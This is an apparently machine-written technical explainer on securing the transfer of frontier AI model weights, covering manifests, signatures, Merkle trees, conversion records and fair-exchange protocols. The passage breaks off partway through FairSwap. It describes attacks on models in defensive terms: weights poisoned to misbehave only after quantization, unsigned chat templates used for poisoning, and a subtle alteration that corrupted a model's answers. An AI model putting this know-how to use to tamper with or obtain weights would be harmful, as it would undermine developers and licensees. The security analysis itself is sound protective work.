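# Securing the transfer of frontier AI model weights between developers, licensees and custodians

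## What is handed over, who the parties are, and what can go wrong

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learned in training. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, stores them as files, and anyone with the files, enough computing power and suitable software can run the model. Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. Their weights are very expensive to produce but cost very little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to run a model over a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both models are now old, but training still costs far more than use, which makes weights worth stealing.

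Most customers never receive any weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get answers back. Some want to run the model on their own premises. The chip maker NVIDIA, in a design for running proprietary models this way, gives two of the usual reasons: the customer wants to process sensitive data in an environment it controls, and it prefers predictable costs to metered fees. The customer may also be a government laboratory, such as Los Alamos, where OpenAI delivered a model. In such cases a file has to move from one organisation to another, and the parties must agree on the order in which they transfer the file, the money and the ability to read the file.

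The licensee is the party that receives the right to run the model. A custodian holds weights or keys for others and may use them only as agreed. A custodian that must hand over its deposit once a stated event occurs is an escrow agent, and the event is the release condition. Whoever operates the machines is also a party, though an easy one to overlook. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the model's owner, the owner of the input data, and the service provider whose computers run the model. If a licensee rents servers from a cloud company, that company is the operator, and its administrators can read whatever the licensee can read unless something prevents it.

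### What a working delivery contains

A weight file has a simple structure. In safetensors, a common format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the file contains no program. It opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists the name, number format and shape of each tensor (a block of numbers). The numbers themselves follow the header.

To use the weights, the recipient also needs the architecture, which is the order and layout of the mathematical operations that use them, and the inference code, which loads the weights and carries out those operations. It also needs the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and turns them into integers, and the configuration files, which record dimensions and default settings. The parts specific to one model are tiny. A copy of Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 TB on Hugging Face, but its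 main configuration file is 7 kilobytes and its generation settings are 53 bytes. A developer that hands over the weights gains little protection by withholding the architecture because, as RAND points out, an engineer can memorize it and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

These small files can ruin a delivery. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of a widely used open-source inference engine, describes running Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on that engine. The test counted tool calls, the structured requests by which a model asks other software to do something. The engine read only 218 of more than 1,200 potential calls. The weights were fine, and the problem was mostly in the chat template, a short script that wraps a conversation in the markers the model met in training. The engine silently dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start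 of the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of producing a structured reply. After Moonshot corrected the template and tokenizer settings, the number of successful calls rose to about a thousand (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Some errors remained because Moonshot's own service includes a component that stops the model from calling tools it hasn't been offered, and vLLM had no equivalent.

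Moonshot AI has met the same problem as a developer. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported to wrong decoding settings, which govern how the software picks each next token. The company wrote that releasing the weights was "only half the battle". A licensee paying a large fee would do well to have the contract list the decoding settings and anything else needed to run the model correctly.

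A licensee that wants to continue the original training may also ask for the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter (each number among the weights). Adam, a common algorithm, keeps two per parameter. At 32 bits each, they take up 8 TB for a model with one trillion parameters. A licensee that only runs the model does not need the optimizer state.

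The example used throughout is a model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, for which a licensee is to pay a large fee. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1 TB. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* has this many parameters in an 8-bit format, and Liu's copy, *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, divides the weights into 62 files. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) measured the previous version at 958.52 GB. File size depends as much on the number of bits per parameter as on the number of parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters but takes up only 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, because Moonshot stores its weights at about 4 bits each.

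The example file, 8 trillion bits, takes a little over 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second if nothing slows it down. RAND says the size of frontier models helps defenders, because a thief who moves terabytes through a monitored network is easier to notice. Size helps less against a licensee, whose network is supposed to receive a terabyte. The recipient also doesn't need a data centre to run the model. Willison relays a report from the developer Awni Hannun that Kimi K2, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, ran at a usable speed on two Apple computers with 512 GB of memory each.

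### Three kinds of transfer

The simplest transfer gives the licensee readable weights. The licensee can then run the model without asking anyone, train it further, compress it and copy it. The developer's only remaining control is its contract with the licensee. Anyone with access to the licensee's storage can also read the weights, including system administrators, the operator of any rented servers and intruders.

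In another arrangement, the licensee receives an encrypted copy of the model and runs it on its own machines, while the developer keeps control of the key. In NVIDIA's design, the model arrives fully encrypted, and a key-release service must check evidence about the receiving machine's hardware and software before the approved program can read the weights inside protected memory. The licensee gets answers without being able to read the weights, and NVIDIA intends the design to stop the platform's operator from reading them too. The developer does not see the licensee's questions or the model's answers.

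Encrypting the file cannot achieve this alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that running a model requires full access to its weights, because the computation multiplies and adds them. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical for large models, so the weights must be readable somewhere. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted file format that needs little more than an ordinary Python installation to run and makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key. This protects well against someone who steals the file, but less well against a licensee with full control of the machine, because the decrypted weights have to pass through memory that the licensee may be able to inspect.

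The remaining kind of transfer is a deposit, in which a custodian stores the weights or a decryption key for later use and does not run the model. Who can read the weights depends on what the custodian was given. A custodian given unencrypted weights can read them, which makes it as attractive a target as the developer. A custodian given only an encrypted copy or only the key cannot read the weights until it gets the other. The beneficiary, usually the licensee, should be able to read the weights only after the release condition has occurred.

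In all of these arrangements, the developer can normally read its own weights throughout. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss an exception for models with dangerous capabilities, in which the developer could destroy its unencrypted copy as soon as it has made the encrypted one, or train the model inside protected hardware from the start.

### How weights differ from physical goods

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a licensee can appear to return them in good faith while keeping an equally good copy. No inspection of the returned file would reveal this. A crane, by contrast, can only be in one place at a time, so the seller can repossess it if the buyer does not pay. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in the memory of graphics processors, observes that a competitor with a stolen model can reuse it, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost.

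Disclosure also can't be undone, though courts can award damages afterwards. By 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

Model weights are also harder to inspect before a deal than physical goods such as cranes. A prospective licensee can query the model through an API, but that does not establish that the file on offer is the same model. To examine the file freely, the licensee would need a copy of it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962. Buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing.

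Weights can be turned back into something like a physical good. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips made by the company Taalas with one model's weights permanently burned into the silicon. The buyer gets a machine that runs only that model, and a new version requires a new chip. The developer, however, still has the files from which the chip was made. Most licensees still receive the weights as a file.

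### Five ways a transfer can fail

The licensee's first worry is paying for a model and not receiving it. The developer might take the fee and send nothing, or send a terabyte of encrypted data without a working key. The second is harder to spot because well-encrypted data looks random, so a licensee without the key cannot tell an encrypted frontier model from a terabyte of noise.

If the developer moves first, it instead risks delivering the weights without being paid. Once the licensee has readable weights, it may find a reason to withhold the fee, or go bankrupt. The developer cannot use the ordinary remedy of taking the goods back. Cryptographers call an exchange fair when either both parties get what they agreed on or neither does. A plain sale of readable weights is not fair in this sense, whichever side goes first.

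The licensee may also receive the wrong or damaged files even when both sides perform on time. This can happen by accident, such as when one file out of 62 is damaged or the chat template is outdated. It can also be fraud, if the developer supplies an earlier version of the model, one compressed to fewer bits than promised, or one altered to misbehave on particular inputs. These can look alike to the licensee. Moonshot AI complains that users often cannot tell a defect in the model from an error in how it was deployed. When a large fee depends on which it is, that confusion becomes a legal dispute.

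Onward leakage occurs when a licensee legitimately receives the weights and someone else then obtains them, through a careless employee, a network intruder or a secret resale. The leak of a Mistral model in early 2024 is one of the cases in RAND's count. According to *CloakLM*, weights are particularly exposed while a model is running, because operators spread the work over rented processors and shared data centres, and the weights stay the same through millions of requests. A developer with ten licensees has ten more places from which its model can leak, and may be unable to tell which one was the source.

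Finally, the custodian can release the weights too early, too late or never. An early release may happen because the custodian misjudges whether the release condition has been met, or because an intruder takes over the custodian's account and grants himself access. A late release might come a week after the licensee's business has stopped. The custodian may never release the weights if a key is lost, the parties dispute whether the condition occurred, or the custodian itself goes bankrupt. Each additional lock or signature that makes an early release less likely also adds a way for the custodian to be unable to release the weights at all.

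### The basic tools

Encryption turns a file into data that nobody can read without a key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and a typical key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The sender can therefore transfer the example model's encrypted terabyte well in advance, and access then depends on who gets the 32-byte key. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. This method suits short messages, and people often use it to send a symmetric key. Encryption does not control what a recipient does after decrypting the file.

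A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a terabyte. Changing a single bit of the input produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties who compute the same hash can therefore assume they hold the same file, but they can't tell from the hash whether the file contains a good model.

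The holder of a private key can digitally sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if the message has changed or if a different private key produced the signature. In practice, people sign the hash of a large file rather than the file itself. A valid signature doesn't show that the developer is honest, but it ties the file to a key, and through the key to the developer, which matters if the developer later denies having sent the file.

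A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. A party hashes a secret value *v* together with a long random number *r* and publishes the result, *c* = H(*v*, *r*). Later it reveals *v* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c* and compare. The commitment is binding, because the party cannot find a different pair that gives the same *c*, and it is hiding, because *c* reveals nothing useful about *v*. Hiding depends on the random number, because without it an outsider who suspected that *v* was one of a few possible values could hash each of them and see which matched.

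A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks its use for protecting weights and other key parts of AI systems fourth in importance on its research agenda. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the core of the operating system cannot reach the environment's memory, and debugging functions that might expose the program are turned off. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement containing hashes of the software it is running. A key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, can check the attestation against a policy before releasing the key. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which are separate from the main processor and need the same protection. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* names NVIDIA's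 H100 as the first graphics processor to offer it. All of these protections depend on the hardware's signing key staying secret. Someone who extracted that key could forge an attestation for any machine, and the broker would then send them the decryption key for the weights.

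## Checking that the file received is the file promised

A licensee that receives a terabyte of weights in 62 files needs to know whether they are the files the developer agreed to send. It can check this with hashes and signatures, provided the parties agree on the procedure before the transfer.

### From manifest to receipt

The developer first finalizes the complete set of files: the weights, the tokenizer, the configuration, the chat template and any code that loads them. It hashes each file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs every file's path with its hash. The manifest needs a canonical form, meaning one agreed order and layout, so that two people with the same files always produce the same manifest. The developer then signs the manifest with its private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so that signing doesn't change the weight files.

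*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature over the whole manifest. If the developer signed each file separately, new weights could arrive with an outdated tokenizer and every signature would still be valid.

The contract should name the manifest by its hash, along with the hash function and the developer's public key. The developer then cannot substitute another version, even one with a valid signature. If the final weights do not exist when the parties sign, the contract can name only the key, and the licensee depends on the developer to guard it.

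On delivery, the licensee must check the signature, confirm that the manifest's hash matches the one in the contract, and recompute the hash of every file on its own disk to confirm that it matches the manifest. The licensee should also reject any file that the manifest does not list, because an extra script could change how the model runs. CoSAI advises a check right after download and ideally another just before the software loads the weights into memory, since someone may have altered the files in between.

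*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes automating this check on server clusters. The component that downloads the model checks it before passing it to the server that runs it. One setting starts the model even if the check fails and only reports the problem. The paper treats this as a temporary aid for operators who are still migrating, and warns that it provides no integrity guarantee. A licensee shouldn't use that setting to decide whether to accept a paid delivery.

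Finally, the licensee signs a receipt. Model-signing tools check the files but don't produce a receipt, so the parties have to draft one themselves. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) has the closest proposal in the literature, a gate that admits, quarantines or blocks an incoming model and always leaves a machine-readable record of the decision. A receipt for a sale would contain the manifest's hash, the result of the check, the time and the licensee's signature. The developer could use it to prove delivery, and the licensee could no longer claim that the files had arrived damaged. The licensee should confirm only that the bytes match, not that the model performs as promised.

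A developer is in a better position if it sends only an encrypted copy and withholds the key until the licensee signs the receipt, because a licensee that already has readable weights can refuse to sign. This arrangement needs one manifest for the encrypted files and another for the readable files. The licensee can check the first on arrival, but a match shows nothing about the contents, which it can check against the second only after decryption.

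### Checking a terabyte in pieces

A standard hash function works through a file from start to end. A processor core that hashes 1 GB a second would need almost 17 minutes for the example model, and a single flipped bit would produce a mismatch without showing where the damage was. CoSAI therefore suggests hashing portions of very large files separately, which several cores can do at once. The example model divides into 15,625 pieces of 64 MB, and their hashes total 500 KB.

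A Merkle tree condenses this list into one value. The program joins the hashes of each pair of neighboring pieces end to end and hashes the result, which roughly halves the number of hashes. It repeats this with the new hashes until only one, the root, remains. With 15,625 pieces, this takes 14 rounds. The root is only 32 bytes long but depends on every bit of the terabyte. The contract must specify the piece size, since a different size gives a different root.

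Anyone who holds only the root can still check a single piece. The sender supplies the piece, its position, and the neighbouring hash from each level of the tree (at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes). The recipient hashes the piece, joins the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour up the tree. If the final value equals the root, the piece belongs to the model, because a false piece would pass only if someone had found two different inputs with the same hash.

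A licensee with the whole file hardly needs such proofs, as half a megabyte of hashes is easy to send. They are more useful in a dispute, because an arbitrator who has only the contract can check one contested piece without seeing the other 15,624. If a piece arrives damaged, the developer can resend it in about a twentieth of a second at 10 gigabits per second, whereas resending the whole file would take another 13 minutes. Merkle trees also help with updates. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) modifies only some of a model's parameters, so the developer should measure and sign the changes rather than start again. If an update alters only one piece, the developer has to recompute only that piece's hash and the hashes above it in the tree.

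Checking a random sample is tempting but risky. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, apply a standard formula for the chance of catching an alteration this way. If *m* of *N* pieces are false and the recipient checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* pieces out of *a*. If 1 percent of the example's pieces are false, 300 checks will find at least one about 95 percent of the time. If only one piece is false, 1,000 checks have a 6.4 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance takes 14,844 checks. Sampling will therefore catch a failing disk but probably not a careful saboteur. The same arithmetic governs tests of whether a custodian still holds a deposited file. A licensee that has received the whole model should hash all of it.

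### Who vouches for the key

A licensee can trust a signature only as far as it can trust that the key belongs to the developer. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) allows several ways to establish this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) formalised it in June 2025 with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, with a signature over the whole. The signature file also contains the material needed to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

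The simplest option is a bare key pair that nobody vouches for. This is adequate for two companies that negotiate face to face, since they can print the public key in the contract. The developer can instead use a certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named organisation. The certificate can come from the developer's own certificate authority or an outside one, and the licensee has to trust whoever issued it. A self-signed certificate adds a name to the key but no independent assurance that the key belongs to that organisation.

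The remaining option is Sigstore, an open-source signing system that doesn't require the developer to store a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which the developer or its training software logs in through an identity provider. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The licensee checks for the expected identity instead of a particular key. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to verify that the signature came from a specific IBM email address, though it calls the feature experimental.

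Sigstore records each signing in a transparency log, a public list from which the operator cannot remove entries unnoticed. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main OMS tool, recipients can check a proof that the signature is in the log, and developers can watch for signatures they did not expect. If a rogue employee signs an altered model in the company's name and sends it to a single customer, the company can find the entry, but only if someone checks the log. The documentation tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

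For a private sale, the developer may want a private log, because a public entry reveals that the developer signed something and when, and it could help someone offered a stolen copy confirm that it is genuine. The tool can work with a private Sigstore installation. Licensees whose machines have no internet connection can use ordinary keys or certificates instead, as *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* recommends for isolated clusters.

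Adoption is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Version 1.1.1 of the tool, from October 2025, is still labelled "alpha". OpenSSF has also experimented with automatic signing on Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that Kaggle would sign each model with the uploader's identity. Such a signature identifies the account that uploaded the files, which may not belong to the organisation that trained the model.

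*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signatures. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard. Each stage in a model's life gets a signed record: the training data, the full weights, any compressed version, the deployment on particular hardware, and each answer. Every record contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the training data. A root key that lasts for years certifies model-signing keys that last for months, and these certify short-lived keys that sign the answers. The draft explains how to revoke a compromised short-lived key, but not a compromised model-signing key, which is the one a licensee relies on when it accepts delivery.

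### Converted and compressed copies

Even a harmless change to a file breaks the match. If a licensee repacks the 62 weight files into 16, every number in the model stays the same but every file hash changes. Hashing each tensor instead of each file solves this problem, and Sharif's draft takes this approach for large models. The OMS tool currently hashes only whole files or pieces of files.

Quantization, which stores the weights at fewer bits each, is harder to check because it changes the numbers, so the developer's signature on the original covers none of the resulting files. Liu and Tsai studied how often an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file, using the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded everything needed. The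 source weights and calibration data seemed to be available for as many as 148, but no repository fully described the build of the conversion program.

These details affect the result. On some processors, a program can multiply and add in a single step and round once, rather than rounding after each operation. The small difference can make the quantizer choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories using what the publishers had disclosed, and only one matched. After they added the missing build setting and the exact precision of each tensor, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and five on another. Turning off the combined multiply-and-add step also made the outputs identical across the two platforms in their main test, with no measurable loss of quality.

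Some quantizers run the model over sample text, called calibration data, to measure which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recalculated these measurements from the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly, and using the new values changed 141 of 335 tensors in the compressed model. A developer therefore has to supply the original measurements, not just the text.

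The converter's signature on its output would show who made the file but not that it was faithfully converted from the original, because a dishonest converter can also sign a doctored file. Liu and Tsai propose a signed conversion record that contains the hash of the source weights, the precision of each tensor, the calibration measurements, the program version and build settings, and the tokenizer and other accompanying files. Anyone with the inputs can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

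Sharif's draft allows some numerical error. Its record gives the hashes of both versions and of the quantization program, and the size of the error in each layer. A recipient rejects the file if the errors are too large. Liu and Tsai tested a comparable statistical check and found that it can miss targeted changes. They slightly altered the numbers for a single word in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, keeping each change within the check's limit, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts, though an exact comparison of hashes would have detected the altered file every time.

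A licensee that bought the 8-bit version of a proprietary frontier model cannot repeat the conversion for an exact comparison, because it does not have the developer's full-precision weights. An auditor whom both sides trust could repeat it, or the developer could run the conversion in a trusted execution environment and provide an attestation of the program and its inputs. It may be simpler to treat the 8-bit files as the product. The developer signs those files, the contract names them, and the licensee runs its acceptance tests on them. A conversion record is then needed only if someone makes another version, such as a 4-bit one for smaller machines.

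### When a valid signature covers a harmful file

A thief who steals the developer's signing key can sign any file, and the licensee's software will accept it. The best protection is the hash written in the contract, which a false manifest will not match. Later updates lack this protection if the contract names only the key. The developer can keep the key in a hardware device that signs without releasing it, or use Sigstore's short-lived certificates, which leave little to steal. The parties could also confirm each update's hash through a second channel, such as a phone call between named employees.

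Sometimes harmful content gets into the files before anyone signs them, even though the signing key is safe. HiddenLayer cites the SolarWinds attack, in which compromised software libraries went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid signature. CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its release. Signing early shortens that period but doesn't protect against sabotage during training.

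Malicious code is the most direct danger. Files in some older formats, including Python's pickle, can run commands as soon as a program opens them. The safetensors format avoids this, but a delivery may also include custom code to load or convert the model. Tan and colleagues want developers to declare any such code and state the file format, so that the recipient can ban unsafe formats and scan the rest. A cautious licensee would also load the model for the first time on an isolated machine and watch for unexpected network connections.

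Files that contain no weights can also cause harm. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other small files that developers often change after signing or never sign. Signing the entire delivery and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack. The OMS tool can cover such files, but it also lets the signer leave some out, and an example in Sigstore's documentation excludes the README. The licensee should therefore check the manifest for omissions.

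In a subtler attack, the attacker prepares weights that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization compresses them. Sharif cites research in which such attacks succeeded 88.7 percent of the time. Repeating the conversion does not reveal the attack, because an honest conversion of these weights also produces the malicious model.

### What a matching hash proves

Matching hashes mean identical bytes, which rules out damage or tampering in transit. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can add claims to the signed record, such as a benchmark score, which the licensee can hold against the developer if the score turns out to be false. Checking the score requires testing what the model does.

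A valid signature also doesn't prove who made the weights. CoSAI presents signing as a way to protect intellectual property, because an impostor cannot pass off its own model as the work of a developer that signs everything it releases. But someone who has stolen a model can still sign it with their own key and sell it as their own work, and every check will pass. The real developer would have better evidence if it had logged its own signature first, but the buyer would have to know where to look for it.

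Nor can a hash reveal how many other copies exist or which licensee leaked one, since identical files have identical hashes.

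## Making payment and delivery depend on each other

A licensee can check a file's hash to confirm that it is the right file, but the check doesn't settle whether the licensee should pay the fee before or after receiving the readable weights.

*Fair Exchange*, a survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements for an exchange in which each party starts with an item and a description of what it wants in return. If both parties follow the protocol and both items match their descriptions, each must end up with the other's item. A party that follows the protocol must always be able to finish, either in success or cancellation. If someone cheats or an item does not match its description, no honest party may lose anything valuable. In a model transfer, the items are the fee and the model, and the model's description can be as simple as the hash of its manifest.

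A protocol in which nobody sends anything would satisfy the last two conditions, so the difficulty is satisfying them while also completing the sale.

### Why two parties cannot manage it alone

Two parties who distrust each other cannot meet all three conditions without outside help. Many papers, including *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022), cite a 1999 technical report by Pagnia and Gärtner for this result. Pagnia and Gärtner's later survey with Vogt gives a short version of the argument, which it credits to Even and Yacobi (1980).

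Suppose a fair protocol existed, consisting of rounds in which the parties send each other a message. Some round *n* must be the first after which the licensee has enough information to read the weights. The developer trusts nobody, so it takes part in round *n* only if it received the money in an earlier round. After round *n* − 1, the developer therefore has the fee and the licensee still cannot read the weights. If the developer stops there, the exchange is unfair, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works with the roles reversed.

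Splitting the exchange into tiny steps reduces the problem. *Privacy-preserving FairSwap* (Avizheh, Haffey and Safavi-Naini, 2022) mentions gradual release as one way to get a degree of fairness without a third party. The developer might reveal its 256-bit key one bit at a time and collect 1/256 of the fee for each bit. But a licensee that has 216 bits can stop paying and try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion combinations of the other 40. An ordinary computer can do this in about a day, and the licensee saves almost 16 percent of the fee. The developer could also send false bits, which the licensee would not notice until the end.

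Better clocks and networks don't help either, because Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar impossibility for systems in which messages arrive within a known time, unless there is a participant that everyone trusts from the start. *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) showed that, when machines can crash, fair exchange is neither harder nor easier than consensus, the problem of getting several machines to agree on one value. Many had assumed that fair exchange was harder, but some ways of detecting crashes make fair exchange possible and not consensus, while others do the reverse.

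Pagnia and colleagues require a third party to be trustworthy and available. A trustworthy third party will not conspire with either side, and both sides know what it will do. An available one keeps its records through a crash and eventually answers every request. A bank, a court and a public blockchain can all play this role, but they differ in how much information each receives.

### A third party that acts only in disputes

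The most direct arrangement is for both sides to send their items to a trustee, who checks them and passes each one to the other side. For a frontier model, the seller has to give the trustee about a terabyte of weights in readable form for every sale, and nobody can complete a sale while the trustee is offline.

*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, describes a protocol that needs a third party only if someone cheats or crashes. It relies on verifiable encryption. Each side encrypts its item with the third party's public key and sends the result to the other side, along with a proof that the third party could decrypt it and find the promised item. Neither side can open what it has received. They then exchange the real items directly. If one side fails to deliver, the other takes the encrypted item to the third party, who opens it. The protocol was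 designed for digital signatures, which can represent things like electronic cheques, but it also works for data encrypted under a suitable key. A typical exchange takes a few rounds of messages, totalling a few kilobytes.

Pagnia and colleagues describe a simpler version for a product and a payment, which suits model weights well. The developer picks a random key *R* and computes

*EP* = Enc(*R*, product), *H* = hash(*EP*), *RT* = Enc(trustee's public key, *R*).

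The developer signs a record containing the descriptions of the product and the payment, the trustee's name, *H* and *RT*, and sends everything to the licensee. The licensee checks the signature and the hash, then pays, and the developer sends *R*. If the developer takes the money but doesn't send *R*, the licensee brings the signed record to the trustee, who decrypts *RT* and gives the licensee the key. The trustee never has to store a terabyte of data and does nothing if the sale is honest.

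The licensee cannot tell beforehand whether *RT* contains *R* or whether *EP* contains the model. If either does not, the trustee can establish who cheated but cannot produce the weights. The trustee could prevent this by inspecting the model in advance, encrypting it and signing the result, after which it would need to keep only the key. But the developer would then have to let the trustee read the weights. Because the arrangement is meant to limit who can read them, many developers would probably prefer the weaker guarantee.

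According to Asokan and colleagues, earlier optimistic protocols relied on time limits, which left one side waiting if they were long and exposed the other to cheating if they were short. In their protocol, either side can go to the third party at any time and force the exchange to a fair end. This works because the third party handles requests one at a time and remembers its decisions, so one side cannot cancel an exchange after the third party has completed it for the other.

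Pagnia and colleagues also give the rule that if the trustee can take back one party's item, that party should go first. Nobody can take back readable weights, but some payments can be reversed for a few weeks. The licensee should therefore pay first, by a method the trustee can reverse, and the parties should settle any dispute before the reversal period ends.

### Sending the encrypted copy first

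All of the protocols below deliver the encrypted terabyte before any money moves. What remains is to exchange the fee for a 32-byte key, which takes an instant and fits into a single message. Each side still has something to lose along the way:

| Step | What the developer can lose | What the licensee can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the encrypted copy | Bandwidth, and the weights if the key ever leaks | Time and storage |
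| The licensee locks up the fee | Nothing more | The use of the money until the deadline |
| The developer reveals the key and claims the fee | The weights, if the key becomes visible but the claim fails | The fee, if the key opens the wrong file or no file |
| The licensee decrypts the files | Control over further copies | The fee, if the files are the promised ones but the model disappoints |

The biggest gap is in the third row. Before paying, the licensee needs some assurance that the key on offer will decrypt the terabyte of data into the promised files.

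The protocols below use a blockchain as the third party. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on it that can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. *FileBounty* (2020) notes that people now generally treat smart contracts as trusted third parties. The contracts run as written and are usually available, but any data sent to them becomes public. Once the developer sends the decryption key to the contract, anyone who has captured the encrypted copy can read the weights. The developer should therefore send that copy over a connection that adds its own layer of encryption, and the licensee has to guard the copy as carefully as the weights.

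### Zero-knowledge contingent payment

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a zero-knowledge contingent payment, the seller uses one to show that the key fits the file. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *VeriML*, a system for checking paid machine-learning work, summarise the protocol. The developer encrypts the file *f* with a key *k*, computes

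*c* = Enc(*k*, *f*), *s* = SHA256(*k*),

and sends the licensee *c*, *s* and a proof. The proof shows that *s* is the hash of the key that decrypts *c*. For a sale of weights, it should also show that the decrypted file has the hash named in the contract. If the proof is valid, the licensee posts a payment that anyone who supplies a value with the hash *s* can collect. The developer collects it by publishing *k*, and the licensee uses *k* to decrypt the file.

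This hash-locked payment needs a refund option in case the developer never publishes the key. *Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency* (Khabbazian, 2025) gives a Bitcoin version with two branches. The developer can take the money with its signature and a value whose hash is *s*. After a deadline *T*, the licensee can take the money back with its signature alone. The developer's branch stays open after *T*, so the two sides can then race to claim the money. If the developer publishes the key at the last minute and its transaction is delayed, it may lose both the weights and the fee. It should claim the money well before *T*, or let the sale lapse and keep the key secret.

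In 2017 Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues published an attack on the protocol in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*. The protocol's type of proof depends on public parameters that somebody has to generate honestly. Existing protocols let the buyer generate them, because the buyer is the one a false proof would hurt. But a dishonest buyer could choose malformed parameters that made the seller's proof leak information about the goods. The researchers tested this on a demonstration that sold sudoku solutions, and learned the value of a cell without paying.

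Leaking one number from a terabyte of weights would be harmless, but the secret inputs to the proof also include the 256-bit key, and a dishonest licensee that could extract it would not need to pay. The developer can protect itself by checking that the parameters are well formed before it proves anything, or by using parameters that independent parties generated together.

File size is harder to deal with because the proof must cover encrypting and hashing the entire file, and these proofs take far more computing than the operations themselves. Zhao and colleagues list the computation needed to verify large files among the known drawbacks.

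### FairSwap

FairSwap (Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, 2018) avoids the computationally heavy proof and gives the licensee a period to complain after seeing the key.

Avizheh and colleagues explain how it works. The parties first write the description of the goods as a circuit, a series of small calculations called gates that ends in true or false. For a file with an agreed Merkle root, the gates hash pairs of values, and the last gate compares the result with the root. The developer encrypts the file and the result of every gate, builds another Merkle tree over this encrypted sequence, and sends the new tree's root to the smart contract. The developer sends the sequence itself directly to the licensee, who then deposits the fee. The developer then reveals the key through the contract.

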